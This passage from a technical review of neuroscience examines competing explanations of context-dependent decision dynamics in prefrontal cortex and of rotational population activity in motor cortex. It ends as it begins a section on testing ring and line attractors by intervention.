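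Most units responded to a mixture of motion, colour, context and the coming choice. To separate these signals, the researchers first kept only the top 12 principal components, which removed much of the noise. They then used regression to estimate how strongly each unit's firing depended on each variable. The estimates for one variable, taken across all units, give a direction in state space. The researchers adjusted the four directions to lie at right angles and used them as axes for choice, motion, colour and context. The paths along these axes were reliable. When the trials were split randomly in half, the paths from one half explained 94 per cent of the variance in the other.

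### Irrelevant evidence that still arrived

In monkey A, irrelevant motion moved the prefrontal state along the motion axis about as far as relevant motion did. Strong irrelevant motion even moved it further than medium-strength relevant motion, yet it had almost no effect on the monkey's choice, while the medium-strength relevant motion had a large effect. The size of the arriving signal therefore couldn't explain which signal the monkey used. These results conflict with a common explanation of attention called early filtering, in which the brain weakens an irrelevant signal in sensory areas before it reaches the prefrontal cortex.

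While the dots were on the screen, the state moved gradually along the choice axis towards one of two ends, as if adding up evidence. Its path also curved away from the axis, by an amount that depended on the strength of the motion or colour. By the time the dots disappeared, the state had returned to the axis but kept its position along it.

Mante and colleagues considered two other explanations, in which context rotates either the motion axis or the choice axis so that the two line up only when motion matters. They rejected both because their estimate of each axis pointed in nearly the same direction in both contexts.

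The second monkey, F, gave similar results for motion. Its pattern of activity for colour closely resembled the pattern for choice, as early filtering would predict, but a weak colour signal was also present in both contexts. The researchers could therefore neither accept nor reject early filtering of colour in this monkey. Their argument against early filtering rests on motion in both monkeys and colour in one.

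### The selection vector

The researchers then trained a recurrent network on a version of the task. All its units received noisy motion and colour signals and an input indicating the context, and training required only the correct choice at the end. Nothing in the design weakened the irrelevant signal. The network's paths reproduced the main features of the monkeys' paths, except that the bend away from the choice axis lasted as long as the input did, whereas in the monkeys it faded earlier.

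With the sensory inputs set to zero, a fixed-point search found an approximate line attractor in each context, with a stable state at each end, one for each choice. Only one line existed at a time, depending on the context input. Mante and colleagues placed the network at points on a line and gave it a one-millisecond pulse of motion. The pulse initially moved the state about equally far along the line in both contexts. As the state then settled back onto the line, it moved further in the same direction if motion was relevant and moved back if it was irrelevant.

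Two variables are enough to show how this can happen. Let x be position along the line and y be distance from it:

dx/dt = cy, dy/dt = −y

Every point with y = 0 is a fixed point whatever the value of c, so the line of fixed points is the same in both contexts. If a pulse moves the state from (0, 0) to (1, 1), x then changes by c as y decays to zero, and the state comes to rest at x = 1 + c. The same pulse therefore adds 2 to x when context sets c to 1, and 0 when context sets c to −1.

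In general, a pulse i moves the state along the line by the dot product s · i, where s is the selection vector. In the example, s = (1, c). The line lies along the right eigenvector with eigenvalue 0, and s is the left eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, with the same role as the left eigenvectors in the sentiment networks. In the network of Mante and colleagues, the context input turns the selection vector towards the relevant signal and perpendicular to the irrelevant one, while the line keeps its direction.

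### From similar paths to a shared mechanism

The network was trained only on the task, yet it produced paths like those in the monkeys, which made its mechanism a natural candidate for the brain's. Mante and colleagues described the mechanism as sufficient to explain the data but allowed that the brain might have others. They also reported that firing rates in monkey A's middle temporal area, which processes visual motion, did not change consistently with context.

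However, similar paths identify the mechanism only if other mechanisms would produce different paths, and the example above shows why they may not. In that example, c could stay at 1 in both contexts, keeping the selection vector at (1, 1), while context changes the pulse instead. A relevant pulse of (1, 1) still counts as 2. An irrelevant pulse of (1, −1) is just as large and at first moves the state equally far along the line, but it ends up counting as 0. The change of sign in y would be easy to see with two variables, but a population of hundreds of units has many more directions, and a plot of four axes leaves most of them out.

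### Two linear models of the same recordings

Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, tested this possibility by fitting models directly to the monkey recordings. Their models had the form

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Bₘuₘ(t) + B꜀u꜀(t)

where x is a hidden state of few dimensions and each unit's activity is a weighted sum of its entries. The matrix A describes the recurrent dynamics, uₘ and u꜀ are the motion and colour inputs, and the B matrices determine how those inputs enter the state. One class of model could change A with context but had fixed B matrices, as in the selection-vector account. The other had a fixed A and could change the B matrices. The fitting procedure estimated the inputs from the recordings, with a penalty on strong inputs so that they could not simply reproduce the activity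 by themselves.

Models with changing dynamics and models with changing inputs predicted held-out types of trial about equally well. The best of the first kind had 16 hidden dimensions and the best of the second had 18, and both used three dimensions for each input. The fits explained only about 27 per cent of the variance in monkey A's recordings, but the researchers had not smoothed the data and had included units that rarely fired. A more flexible model without the linear dynamics did little better, so linearity was not the main reason for the unexplained variance.

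Both classes of model also reproduced the published paths, including the large deflections from irrelevant evidence. In the models with changing inputs, the inputs were weaker on average when they were irrelevant, by 38 per cent for motion and 22 per cent for colour. The directions in which they encoded the evidence turned by about 33 degrees for motion and 25 for colour. These modest changes were enough to explain the monkey's choices. Complete early filtering is still ruled out because the irrelevant evidence arrives, but partial weakening combined with a change of direction remains possible. According to Soldado-Magraner and colleagues, the weakening is within the range of some attention effects that other researchers have measured in sensory areas.

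A model in which context could change only the starting state fit the recordings much worse, so explaining them requires some change in the inputs or the dynamics. A model in which context could change both fit no better than the models in which it could change only one, so the brain could be combining the two.

The researchers also fitted both classes to activity from a trained recurrent network whose mechanism they already knew, in which the inputs did not change with context. Both classes again fitted equally well, even though only one matched how the network worked. The wrong class did give a less plausible model, with a very large number of hidden dimensions and extreme amplification of some inputs. Neither class had these problems when fitted to the monkey recordings, so this check gives no reason to prefer one of them for the brain.

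The fits also raised doubts about how closely the trained network resembled the monkeys. Between 35 and 55 per cent of the modes fitted to monkey A decayed slowly, compared with 20 to 22 per cent for the network. In the monkey, evidence seemed to pass first through modes that rotated and decayed fairly quickly, and then into slower ones that did not rotate. In *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) had described steady accumulation first and rotation later, so even the timing of a feature as prominent as rotation depends on the method of analysis.

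### Whether there is a line attractor at all

Both linear models have at least one mode that decays slowly enough to hold evidence for the length of a trial. Other work raises doubts about the single line of fixed points. Cohen, Aoi and colleagues (2020), in the preprint *Recurrent dynamics of prefrontal cortex during context-dependent decision-making*, trained a network in which each unit had to reproduce the activity of one recorded neuron, and the network as a whole had to reproduce the monkey's choices. Like the original network, it kept both relevant and irrelevant information, but its fixed points formed a grid, with different points for different stimulus conditions. Requiring a network to match individual neurons as well as behaviour can therefore lead to a different solution.

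Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, returned to the original 100-unit design. They looked for a smooth curve that attracts nearby states and captures the slowest part of their motion. With the sensory inputs off, the region where trials begin contained one stable fixed point, and states approached it slowly along such a curve. They concluded that the 2013 "line attractor" was this slow path. With the inputs on, the curve contained two stable points, one for each choice, and an unstable point between them. The relevant input shifted the unstable point, so the starting state fell on the side leading to the correct choice.

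If the evidence stopped partway, a true line attractor would hold the total reached so far, while on the slow path a small total would drift back towards the single stable point, perhaps too slowly to matter within a trial. Marraffa and colleagues also found that the input's immediate effect was sometimes to push the state along the curve towards the wrong choice, even though the network went on to choose correctly. On their account, a steady input works mainly by changing which stable point attracts the state, which is more like a competition between two outcomes than a running total. Their analysis concerns the artificial network, so it cannot establish which description fits the monkeys.

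### Individual rats differ

The discussion so far has assumed that all brains use the same mechanism. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in rats in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*. The rats heard 1.3 seconds of randomly timed pulses, each from the left or right and high or low in pitch. Depending on the context, they had to report which side or which pitch had occurred more often. Standard plots of activity in the rats' frontal cortex looked much like those from the monkeys.

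The researchers, who included Mante and Sussillo, started from the rule that a pulse moves the state along the line by s · i. To solve the task, this product must be larger when the pulse is relevant. The difference between contexts splits exactly into two terms:

Δ(s · i) = s̄ · Δi + Δs · ī

Here Δ means the relevant value minus the irrelevant value, and a bar means the average over the two contexts. The first term comes from changing the input, and it splits into two parts, one for changes along the line and one for changes at right angles to it. The second term comes from changing the selection vector. Any network that solves the task with parallel lines in the two contexts uses some mixture of these three components.

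Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 recurrent networks, and most of them relied mainly on changing the selection vector. This agreed with the 2013 result, although that study's method of linearising the network could not have detected this kind of input change. Pagan and colleagues then used the equation to construct networks with other mixtures of selection-vector and input changes, all of which produced paths similar to those in the recordings. As in Qian and Pehlevan's experiments, ordinary training had found only some of the solutions that work.

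The timing of the response to a pulse is more informative. If context changes the input along the line, relevant and irrelevant pulses immediately affect the choice axis differently. With either of the other two components, the difference starts at zero and grows as the state settles. In recordings from seven rats, this timing varied widely between animals, and even between location and pitch in the same animal, although all the rats performed well.

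The theory also predicts that behaviour depends on how quickly context takes effect. When the effect of context takes time to grow, context has little time to change the influence of a pulse just before the decision, so the difference in the weight a rat gives to relevant and irrelevant pulses should shrink towards the end of the sequence. When the effect is immediate, the difference should stay constant. The researchers measured the neural timing from pulses in the first half of the sequence and the behavioural weights from pulses in the second half. The slopes of the two measures correlated at −0.73, with the negative sign the theory predicts. This is stronger evidence than a resemblance between paths because the theory linked two separate measurements in advance.

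The evidence shows that individual rats differ in how quickly context takes effect, and hence in how much they rely on input changes along the line. But it cannot distinguish a change in the selection vector from an input change at right angles to the line, because both take effect gradually. We therefore do not know which of the slower rats, if any, used the mechanism from 2013.

Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, connect these mechanisms to a network's wiring. They built the connection matrix from pairs of patterns. One pattern in each pair picks out part of the activity, and the other determines where the result goes. A network with one pair (a rank-one network) can solve the task, but its selection vector cannot change with context. They also built a network with three pairs that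 relied entirely on changing the selection vector. It first sent each input to an intermediate pattern, and context controlled the step from that pattern to the decision. The two networks could not be told apart from the usual plots of choice and input axes.

Their rank-one network received the same signals in both contexts. The context input altered how sensitive each unit was, which changed the pattern that the same signal produced. "Changing the input" therefore does not require filtering in an earlier brain area, and a similar change could happen within the prefrontal cortex.

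### Irrelevant signals that the axes missed

Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, challenged the original observation that irrelevant evidence remained strong. Their method explains the activity y of many neurons through a small circuit with eight nodes, two each for context, motion, colour and choice:

y = Qx, dx/dt = −x + f(Wx + Vu)

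The matrix Q maps the activity x of the nodes onto the neurons, W contains the connections between nodes, V brings in the task inputs u, and f sets negative values to zero. The method fits the three matrices together and requires the small circuit to make the correct choices. The circuit model looks for patterns whose interactions could produce the behaviour, whereas the 2013 regression looked for patterns that correlate with motion or colour.

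The researchers first applied the method to a trained network of 50 units, where the small circuit explained 96 per cent of the variance in activity. In the circuit, the node for each context inhibited the nodes for the irrelevant feature. When they weakened the corresponding pattern of connections in the full network, colour began to influence the network's choices in the motion context, as the small circuit predicted. They also found the selection vector in their networks and interpreted it as a local, linear description of this inhibition, so the two accounts may describe the same mechanism at different levels.

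In the recordings from both monkeys, the method found patterns for motion and colour that were clearly weaker when the feature was irrelevant. When Langdon and Engel removed the connections between nodes and refitted the model, the irrelevant signals appeared much less suppressed, as in the earlier studies, so the same data contain both kinds of pattern.

Stimulating the trained network along the motion pattern from the small circuit shifted its choices. Equally strong stimulation along a pattern chosen because it predicted the motion most accurately had little effect. An experimenter can therefore read a signal from activity even when the network makes little use of it.

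The evidence from the monkeys is less direct. On trials where motion and colour pointed to opposite choices, the irrelevant signal was less suppressed when the monkey made a mistake. This links the suppression to behaviour but does not show where it begins, since weaker filtering in a sensory area could have the same effect. The small circuit fitted activity well within its own eight dimensions, but these contained only 11 per cent of the total variance in monkey A and 7 per cent in monkey F.

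### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The clearest test would be to perturb prefrontal activity directly. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues simulated pushes at the start of the dots, using principal components that researchers can compute without fitting a model. In the models with changing dynamics, the effects of some pushes grew before fading. In the models with changing inputs, the effects faded from the start, and models with both changes fell in between. These differences were much clearer in the whole state than along the choice axis, so an experimenter would need to record many neurons after the push. Briefly removing the motion or colour evidence would be easier, but in the simulations this produced only subtle differences between the models.

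Recording from sensory areas at the same time would test whether irrelevant signals weaken by the predicted amounts before they reach the prefrontal cortex. The earlier result from the middle temporal area is evidence against such weakening for motion, at least as a consistent change in firing rates. But sensory recordings would not reveal whether context alters the sensitivity of prefrontal neurons themselves.

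Large simultaneous recordings within the prefrontal cortex could show how activity varies from one trial to the next, which the composite data from 2013 cannot. Pagan and colleagues suggest using such recordings to estimate the selection vector in each context, the step missing from their own analysis. With pulsed evidence, the recordings could also show how quickly context takes effect in each animal. According to Zhang and colleagues, changing the selection vector requires at least one pattern of activity, besides those for the input and the choice, whose effect on the decision depends on context. Researchers could look for such a pattern in these recordings.

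## Rotating activity in motor cortex during reaching

In *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012) found that when a monkey reaches, the joint activity of neurons in its motor cortex rotates through state space for about one turn, in the same direction whichever way the arm goes. The activity rotates even though the reach itself is not rhythmic, since the arm goes out to its target and stops. They took this as evidence that motor cortex generates movement by following a dynamical rule, much as rhythmic circuits generate swimming or walking. The dispute that followed resembles the one over the prefrontal recordings, because in both cases several mechanisms can produce the same recorded activity.

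### Finding the plane in which activity turns

Four monkeys learned to reach to targets on a screen, with a delay before each go signal to give them time to prepare. Two made straight reaches at instructed speeds, and the other two also made curved reaches around barriers. The researchers recorded 469 single neurons in motor and premotor cortex. They then used implanted electrode arrays to record another 364 units, some of which mixed signals from several neurons. This gave nine data sets, each with 27 to 108 types of reach. The main analysis covers only 200 milliseconds, sampled every 10 milliseconds, starting just before activity changes rapidly at the end of preparation.

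To look for rotation, they devised a method called jPCA. It starts from each neuron's average firing rate for each type of reach, scaled so that the most active neurons do not dominate. At every moment, the researchers subtract the neuron's average across all types of reach, which leaves only the differences between reaches. PCA then reduces the population to its top six components, so the state x is a list of six numbers. The next step is to fit

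dx/dt = Mx

where M must be skew-symmetric, the property that produces pure rotation. The eigenvalues of such a matrix come in pairs, ±iω, and each pair belongs to a plane in which the state turns at ω radians per second. The first jPCA plane is the one with the largest ω.

A skew-symmetric matrix can describe only rotation, so jPCA returns a plane and a rotation speed even when the data hardly rotate. Churchland and colleagues therefore fitted a second, unconstrained matrix and compared how well the two predicted the changes in activity. In the recordings, the skew-symmetric matrix did nearly as well, although it has only 15 adjustable entries and the unconstrained matrix has 36.

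The first plane captured 28 per cent of the variance on average, nearly as much as the second and third principal components together (29 per cent), even though it was chosen for its rotation. In most data sets, activity rotated at different speeds in two or three planes, which together captured 50 to 70 per cent of the variance. Preparatory activity determined where in the plane each trajectory began, and the rest of the path followed fairly predictably from there.

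The whole rotation covered 1 to 1.5 turns, at up to about 2.5 turns per second, but the 200-millisecond window contains much less than that. For the two monkeys with instructed speeds, the fitted ω ranged from 8.8 to 13.5 radians per second, or 0.28 to 0.43 of a turn in the window.

### Simulated neurons and real muscles

Churchland and colleagues shuffled the data in several ways to check that jPCA does not find rotations where none exist, and the rotations disappeared. They also simulated neurons of the traditional kind, each with a preferred direction and a firing rate that depended on the hand's velocity and speed. The simulated populations had the same number of neurons, number of trials and amount of noise as the recordings, but they did not rotate consistently. A version whose neurons also responded to position, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) did not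 rotate consistently either, even though its responses rose and fell several times, as those of real neurons do.

The monkeys' muscle activity did not rotate much either, but rotations could still drive the muscles. The researchers reproduced the activity of the deltoid, a shoulder muscle, by adding together one coordinate from each of two model rotations. For one data set, these ran at 2.8 and 0.3 turns per second. The two frequencies were the same for every reach in a data set, but the size and starting phase of each rotation could vary. The correlation between the model and the muscle activity was 0.97 to 0.99. A close fit is easier to get than these figures suggest, because the model can adjust five numbers for each reach: two sizes, two phases and a constant. The fit shows only that a cortex with rotating activity could plausibly control muscles directly.

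The model's frequencies are fixed, so it also predicts that neural activity will not rotate faster when the arm moves faster, whereas most theories would predict that it does. In the recordings, rotation was slightly slower for fast reaches than for slow ones, at 8.8 against 9.8 radians per second in one monkey and 12.2 against 13.5 in the other. The rotation changed in size rather than speeding up. One would not expect this from a population of neurons that simply tracked hand velocity.

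### The same response a quarter of a cycle later

Two neurons are enough to show why critics were unconvinced. Suppose the first neuron's firing rate, measured from its average, is r₁ = cos ωt, with one cycle every 400 milliseconds. The second neuron has exactly the same response 100 milliseconds later, a quarter of a cycle, so r₂ = sin ωt. The pair (r₁, r₂) starts at (1, 0), reaches (0, 1) after 100 milliseconds, (−1, 0) after 200 and (0, −1) after 300. Since r₁² + r₂² is always 1, it draws a circle. The rates of change are

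dr₁/dt = −ωr₂, dr₂/dt = ωr₁

which is a skew-symmetric rule with a perfect fit. From these equations, the second neuron appears to inhibit the first and the first to excite the second. But the neurons may have no connection at all. A signal from elsewhere could reach one of them 100 milliseconds after the other.

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics*, argued that the original recordings contain such delays. They sorted 218 units from one monkey by the time of their peak firing and found that the units peaked one after another, in roughly the same order for all 108 types of reach. They then simulated neurons that shared only a fixed order of firing with motor cortex. Each neuron responded one millisecond after the one before, and the size of its response was random for each reach. The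 simulation also produced circles, but not when all the neurons responded at once.

With its standard settings, however, jPCA returned only noise for the simulation and for real data in which Lebedev and colleagues had shuffled the reaches separately for each neuron. The circles appeared when the researchers left out the step that subtracts the average across reaches. They also appeared with that step included if half the reaches started later than the others, by 100 milliseconds in the shuffled data. Lebedev and colleagues called the subtraction arbitrary and said it had made the data unsuitable for the method.

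The two-neuron example suggests that the subtraction improves jPCA by making it a stricter test, which a fixed order of firing does not pass by itself. Suppose the order of firing is fixed, but the size of each response depends on the reach. After the subtraction, the state for one reach is (a cos ωt, b sin ωt), where a and b are the amounts by which the two neurons' responses are larger or smaller than average. The state turns anticlockwise if a and b have the same sign, and clockwise if they have opposite signs. When sizes vary independently from neuron to neuron, as in the simulation and the shuffled data, about half the reaches turn each way, so no single matrix fits them all.

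A fixed order does pass if the reaches also differ in some way that affects all the neurons together, such as a change in the size of their responses or the late start that Lebedev and colleagues added. Real reaches could easily differ in such ways. The original shuffles destroy these shared differences along with any dynamical rule, so they can't show which of the two is responsible for the result.

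### Testing for more than a sequence

Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, had already found that the original simulations by Churchland and colleagues left out differences in timing between neurons. Real neurons in motor cortex lead or lag the movement of the hand by varying amounts, with a standard deviation of about 70 milliseconds in earlier recordings. When Michaels and colleagues gave 200 simulated velocity-tuned neurons such lags, the population's activity rotated. The skew-symmetric matrix fitted this activity 79 per cent as well as the unconstrained one, about the same as in real recordings. Plots from jPCA therefore cannot distinguish a traditional model with lags from a dynamical one.

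They then designed a more careful shuffle. It randomly reassigns each neuron's responses among the reaches, then keeps swapping responses between pairs of reaches within neurons until the covariance between neurons is at least 95 per cent similar to the original. The shuffled data preserve every neuron's timing and most of the relationships between neurons, but mix responses from different reaches. If the original data rotate more than almost all of the shuffled versions, the rotation depends on something specific to each reach.

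The velocity-tuned model with lags failed this test because 71 per cent of its shuffled versions rotated more strongly than the original. The two-rotation model of Churchland and colleagues passed, with a p-value below 0.001, and so did the monkey recordings. Ordered delays and simple tuning are therefore not enough to explain the recordings.

A model whose neurons had lags and also responded to position, acceleration and jerk failed the test too, but by a smaller margin, with a p-value of 0.09. The test can also miss a real dynamical system if its rotations begin at the same phase for every reach. Michaels and colleagues offered it only as one control among several. On subsets of the recordings, the test generally needed more than 30 neurons and more than 8 types of reach to find a significant result, so smaller experiments may not reach significance. Lebedev and colleagues objected that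 some of the shuffles could have made the data unsuitable for jPCA, as they believed had happened with their own data.

In *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024) examined 59 recordings from several brain areas and found a wave of activity in all of them. The wave runs through neurons sorted by the time their activity peaks, so it need not cross the surface of the brain. They showed mathematically that such a wave is sufficient, but not necessary, for activity to rotate during a single type of movement. For activity to rotate together across all types of movement, average activity must differ enough between types compared with the variation among neurons within each type. This agrees with the two-neuron example, where shared changes in size preserve the rotation and independent changes destroy it.

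Kuzmina and colleagues concluded that the rotations are a real property of the data and that jPCA does not create them. This conclusion matters because Lebedev, the leading critic, was one of the three authors. PCA can produce wave-like components from delayed copies of a single response, but their own measure does not use PCA. In their view, though, the rotations show only that a wave is present and reveal nothing about the system that produces it. That claim goes further than their evidence. A rotating system would also produce a wave if each neuron followed the rotation at its own phase, so finding the wave does not count against a dynamical rule.

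### Intrinsic and input-driven dynamics

Even a rotation that passes every statistical test may not originate in motor cortex. In the equation dx/dt = f(x, u), intrinsic dynamics are changes that the area's own connections produce from its present state, and input-driven dynamics are changes that arriving signals produce. jPCA fits Mx to the total change. If the input u can be predicted from x, its effect becomes part of M, and the fit looks the same as it would for a self-contained circuit. Churchland and colleagues acknowledged that the circuit behind the rotations was unclear and could include loops through the spinal cord or areas below the cortex.

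The arm itself is one possible source of the rotation. During a reach, its velocity changes before its position does, so the activity of neurons that merely track the two would rotate, much like the pendulum's state. Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021) explored this idea in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, using artificial networks that moved a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. The networks received the joint angles, joint velocities and muscle activity after a delay of 50 milliseconds. They learned to reach to targets and, separately, to return the arm to its place after a push.

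Network activity and joint movement rotated in both tasks, but muscle activity did not. Networks trained without recurrent connections could still do the tasks, and their activity still rotated. For reaching, the skew-symmetric fit accounted for 46 per cent of the variance in the rates of change, compared with 70 per cent with recurrence, and the fastest rotation slowed from 2.1 to 1.4 turns per second. These networks still had a feedback loop through the arm and the senses. Rotations were much weaker when networks learned to follow a target moving at constant speed, a task that disturbs the usual timing between position and velocity.

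Kalidindi and colleagues found that after a push to a monkey's arm, activity rotated about as clearly in somatosensory and parietal areas, which receive and process signals from the body, as in motor cortex. Activity in one somatosensory area also rotated during ordinary reaches by two monkeys. Rotation is therefore poor evidence that an area generates movement by itself.

But feedback from the moving arm cannot explain all of the original result. According to Churchland and colleagues, the hand does not move for about the first 150 milliseconds of the rotation, which is most of their 200-millisecond window. Kalidindi and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not capture the complex activity 100 to 150 milliseconds before movement. They attribute it to internal processing, which may include inputs from other parts of the brain.

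Suresh, Goodman and colleagues (2020) studied grasping in *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp*. They trained monkeys to keep their arms still while a robot brought objects to their hands. As the hand took shape, rotations in motor cortex were weak or absent, and even an unconstrained linear rule predicted changes in activity much less well than it did for reaching. They also measured "tangling", the extent to which similar states are followed by different changes. Tangling should be low when activity follows a smooth rule based on its present state, and high when changing inputs drive it. Motor cortex activity was less tangled than the movement of the arm during reaching, but during grasping it was at least as tangled as the movement of the hand and about as tangled as activity in somatosensory cortex.

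Suresh and colleagues suggest that grasping may involve more input to motor cortex than reaching does, or input that disrupts its intrinsic dynamics more. They could not rule out a dynamical rule with too many dimensions to detect in their sample, which had fewer than 60 motor cortex neurons per monkey in this analysis. The result at least shows that activity in motor cortex does not always rotate. Rotation is also absent from some other areas involved in reaching. *Different population dynamics in the supplementary motor area and motor cortex during reaching* (Lara, Cunningham and Churchland, 2018) compared motor cortex with the neighbouring supplementary motor area, which is also active in preparing and making reaches. Kalidindi and colleagues cite this work as showing no rotation in the supplementary motor area.

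### Cutting the inputs

Sauerbrei, Guo and colleagues tested the role of input more directly in *Motor cortex is an input-driven dynamical system controlling dexterous movement*. They forced a mouse's cortex into an abnormal state just as the mouse was about to reach, and the mouse did not start to move. When they released the cortex, it sometimes produced the normal pattern for reaching without first passing through its usual starting state, and sometimes failed to produce the pattern. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest dynamical account, in which preparation sets the starting state and the later activity follows from it. Both the current state of the cortex and recordings from the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, helped predict how cortical activity would change next, so the experiment supports a mixture of intrinsic and input-driven dynamics.

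Vyas and colleagues reported that the cortex needs continuous input from the thalamus. This does not show what the input contributes, because a circuit that generates its own pattern might still need steady input to stay active. *Revisiting the "Paradox of Stereotaxic Surgery"* (2021) describes a more informative experiment, in which researchers activated the endings of thalamic neurons in motor cortex at different rates. At 4 pulses per second, the path through state space shrank and each pulse disturbed the reach. At 10, the paw oscillated as if in a tremor and the rotation was cut short. At 40, the paw hardly moved. The timing of the input therefore matters as well as its presence, although such strong artificial stimulation may disrupt even a circuit that does not normally take its timing from the thalamus.

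Other connections seem to matter less for the overall pattern. In *Disrupting cortico-cerebellar communication impairs dexterity* (2021), Guo, Sauerbrei and colleagues disturbed communication in mice between the cortex and the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps make movements accurate. The mice usually still began to reach, but their reaches were less precise, and most of the normal activity in the cortex remained.

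In the newest study, *Somatosensory input drives membrane potential dynamics in motor cortex during voluntary limb movement*, Voigt, Rau and colleagues (2026) cut the sensory nerves from one forelimb in mice but left the nerves to its muscles intact. The mice could still reach, but their peak speed fell from 42 to 29 centimetres per second and their average reach time rose from 0.26 to 0.48 seconds. The researchers also measured the voltage inside individual neurons in motor cortex. In intact mice, the voltage began to change about 0.45 seconds before movement, and the change averaged 2.0 millivolts. Without sensation from the limb, it began to change about 0.15 seconds before movement, and the change averaged 0.6 millivolts.

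The argument from the first 150 milliseconds rules out only feedback about the hand's movement, and Voigt and colleagues propose that motor cortex also receives signals about posture, or about muscles tightening before the limb visibly moves. Yet the mice still reached without any of these signals, and the broad change in cortical activity between rest and movement remained, so the brain must generate much of the pattern centrally. The cut was permanent, and the researchers acknowledge that other circuits may have adapted to it. They also recorded from one neuron at a time and did not look for rotations, so we do not know whether the population's activity still rotated.

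### Whether the rotations produce the movement

By 2026, researchers disagreed much less about whether the rotations exist than about where they come from. The experiments on mice had made it hard to argue that motor cortex generates reaches on its own. It remained unclear whether the rotations perform the computation that moves the arm or merely accompany it.

The muscle fits show that rotations could generate muscle commands. The Churchland Lab's *Pattern generation in motor cortex*, an undated statement of the group's position, adds a reason why they might. It reports that the main features of motor cortex activity match surprisingly well those expected of a recurrent network that must produce the observed muscle commands and withstand noise. Low tangling helps to explain how such a network withstands noise. If two similar states must lead to different commands, a small disturbance can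 make the network produce the wrong ones, and rotation is one way to keep such states apart. The argument applies to any network that generates the commands, including one that extends beyond motor cortex.

A good fit is weaker evidence than it seems, though. Lebedev and colleagues used linear regression to turn the original recordings into a figure of eight, and their formula also worked on reaches they had not used to fit it, although nobody thinks that motor cortex computes with figures of eight. Their regression was an easier task than jPCA because its target was the same curve in time for every reach, whereas jPCA must fit one rule to trajectories with different starting points. The result still shows that a pattern can be present and predictable without having a function.

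Michaels and colleagues found a similar problem with using decoding as evidence for the opposing view. They trained a recurrent network to produce the hand velocities for 13 reaches, and its activity rotated much as the monkeys' did. They then decoded the movements from this activity with a traditional method that assumes every neuron has a preferred direction. The method recovered the hand's paths well, even though the preferred directions of the network's units shifted during the reach. Successful decoding therefore does not show that neurons represent movement the way the decoder assumes.

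*Mouse sensorimotor cortex reflects complex kinematic details during reaching and grasping* (2026) continues that older tradition, relating neural activity to detailed measurements of the forelimb, including 24 joint angles. Kuzmina and colleagues note that researchers have tried to decode hand movements from rotations for brain-computer interfaces, but the approach has not been widely adopted.

A direct test would change the phase of the rotation during a reach by moving the neural state to another point in the same plane. If the rotation drives the muscles, their activity should change as the rule predicts, and an equally large push outside the rotating planes should have a different effect. Stimulating the thalamus is too imprecise for this test because it alters the rotation, other cortical activity and the input all at once. Recording from the thalamus during the test would also show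 whether the cortex continues from its new state by itself or its inputs return it to its usual path.

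## Ring, torus and line attractors tested by intervention

A direct test of an attractor is to move the neural state and watch where it goes. Researchers have done this for a ring attractor in the fruit fly and a line attractor in the mouse hypothalamus, but not yet in motor cortex. The fly and mouse attractors are among the best supported in neuroscience. For the neurons that mammals use to navigate, the evidence comes mainly from recordings, though some of it is hard to explain without an attractor.

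### How a ring attractor stores a heading

A heading is an angle, so a memory for it needs a ring of stable states. Picture neurons arranged in a circle, each with a preferred heading θ and a firing rate r(θ). Each neuron excites those with similar headings and inhibits the rest:

dr(θ)/dt = −r(θ) + φ(Σ w(θ − θ′) r(θ′) + b)

The sum runs over all neurons θ′ on the ring. The weight w is positive for small angles and negative for large ones, b is a steady background input, and φ stops firing rates from falling below zero.

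With suitable weights, activity gathers into a single bump. Excitation between neighbours keeps the bump from fading, while the broad inhibition keeps it from spreading and suppresses any other bump. Because w depends only on the angle between two neurons, rotating a steady bump by any angle gives another steady bump. The steady states therefore form a ring, and the bump's position can store any heading. With a finite number of neurons, this symmetry is exact only for rotations by a whole number of neurons, so a small network may hold some headings better than others.

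To follow the animal's turns, the network needs a signal that shifts the bump. Suppose two extra sets of neurons copy the bump and send it back to the ring, one displaced by a small angle δ to the right and the other by δ to the left. When the animal is still, the two balance. A right turn strengthens the first copy by g and weakens the second by g, which adds to the rate of change

g[r(θ − δ) − r(θ + δ)] ≈ −2δg ∂r/∂θ

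A bump that moves at speed v satisfies ∂r/∂t = −v ∂r/∂θ, so this input moves the bump at speed 2δg. When the turn ends, g returns to zero and the bump stays where it is. The network has added up the animal's turning speed over time to get its heading. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* describes such a circuit in flies walking in darkness. A second population of neurons in that circuit carries the turning signal.

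### Four tests of an attractor

Near a ring or line of fixed points, a small push has one part along the attractor, p₁, and one part off it, p₂. If movement off the attractor decays with time constant τ, the displacement after time t is

p₁ + p₂e^(−t/τ)

The effect of a push along the attractor should therefore last, while the effect of a push off it should decay. The third test is Khona and Fiete's condition that activity persist without outside input, and the fourth is whether the neurons' connections could produce the attractor.

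The push along the attractor is the most informative of these tests. Suppose an area has no attractor and copies a signal u from elsewhere, so that dx/dt = (u − x)/τ. If the source contains a ring attractor, the copy will also lie on a ring, persist in darkness and recover from pushes off the ring. But it will also recover from pushes along the ring, because it always returns to u. Even if activity stays where it was pushed, the memory could be held in a loop through other areas or by slow processes inside single cells, so the connections matter as well.

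### Moving the fly's compass

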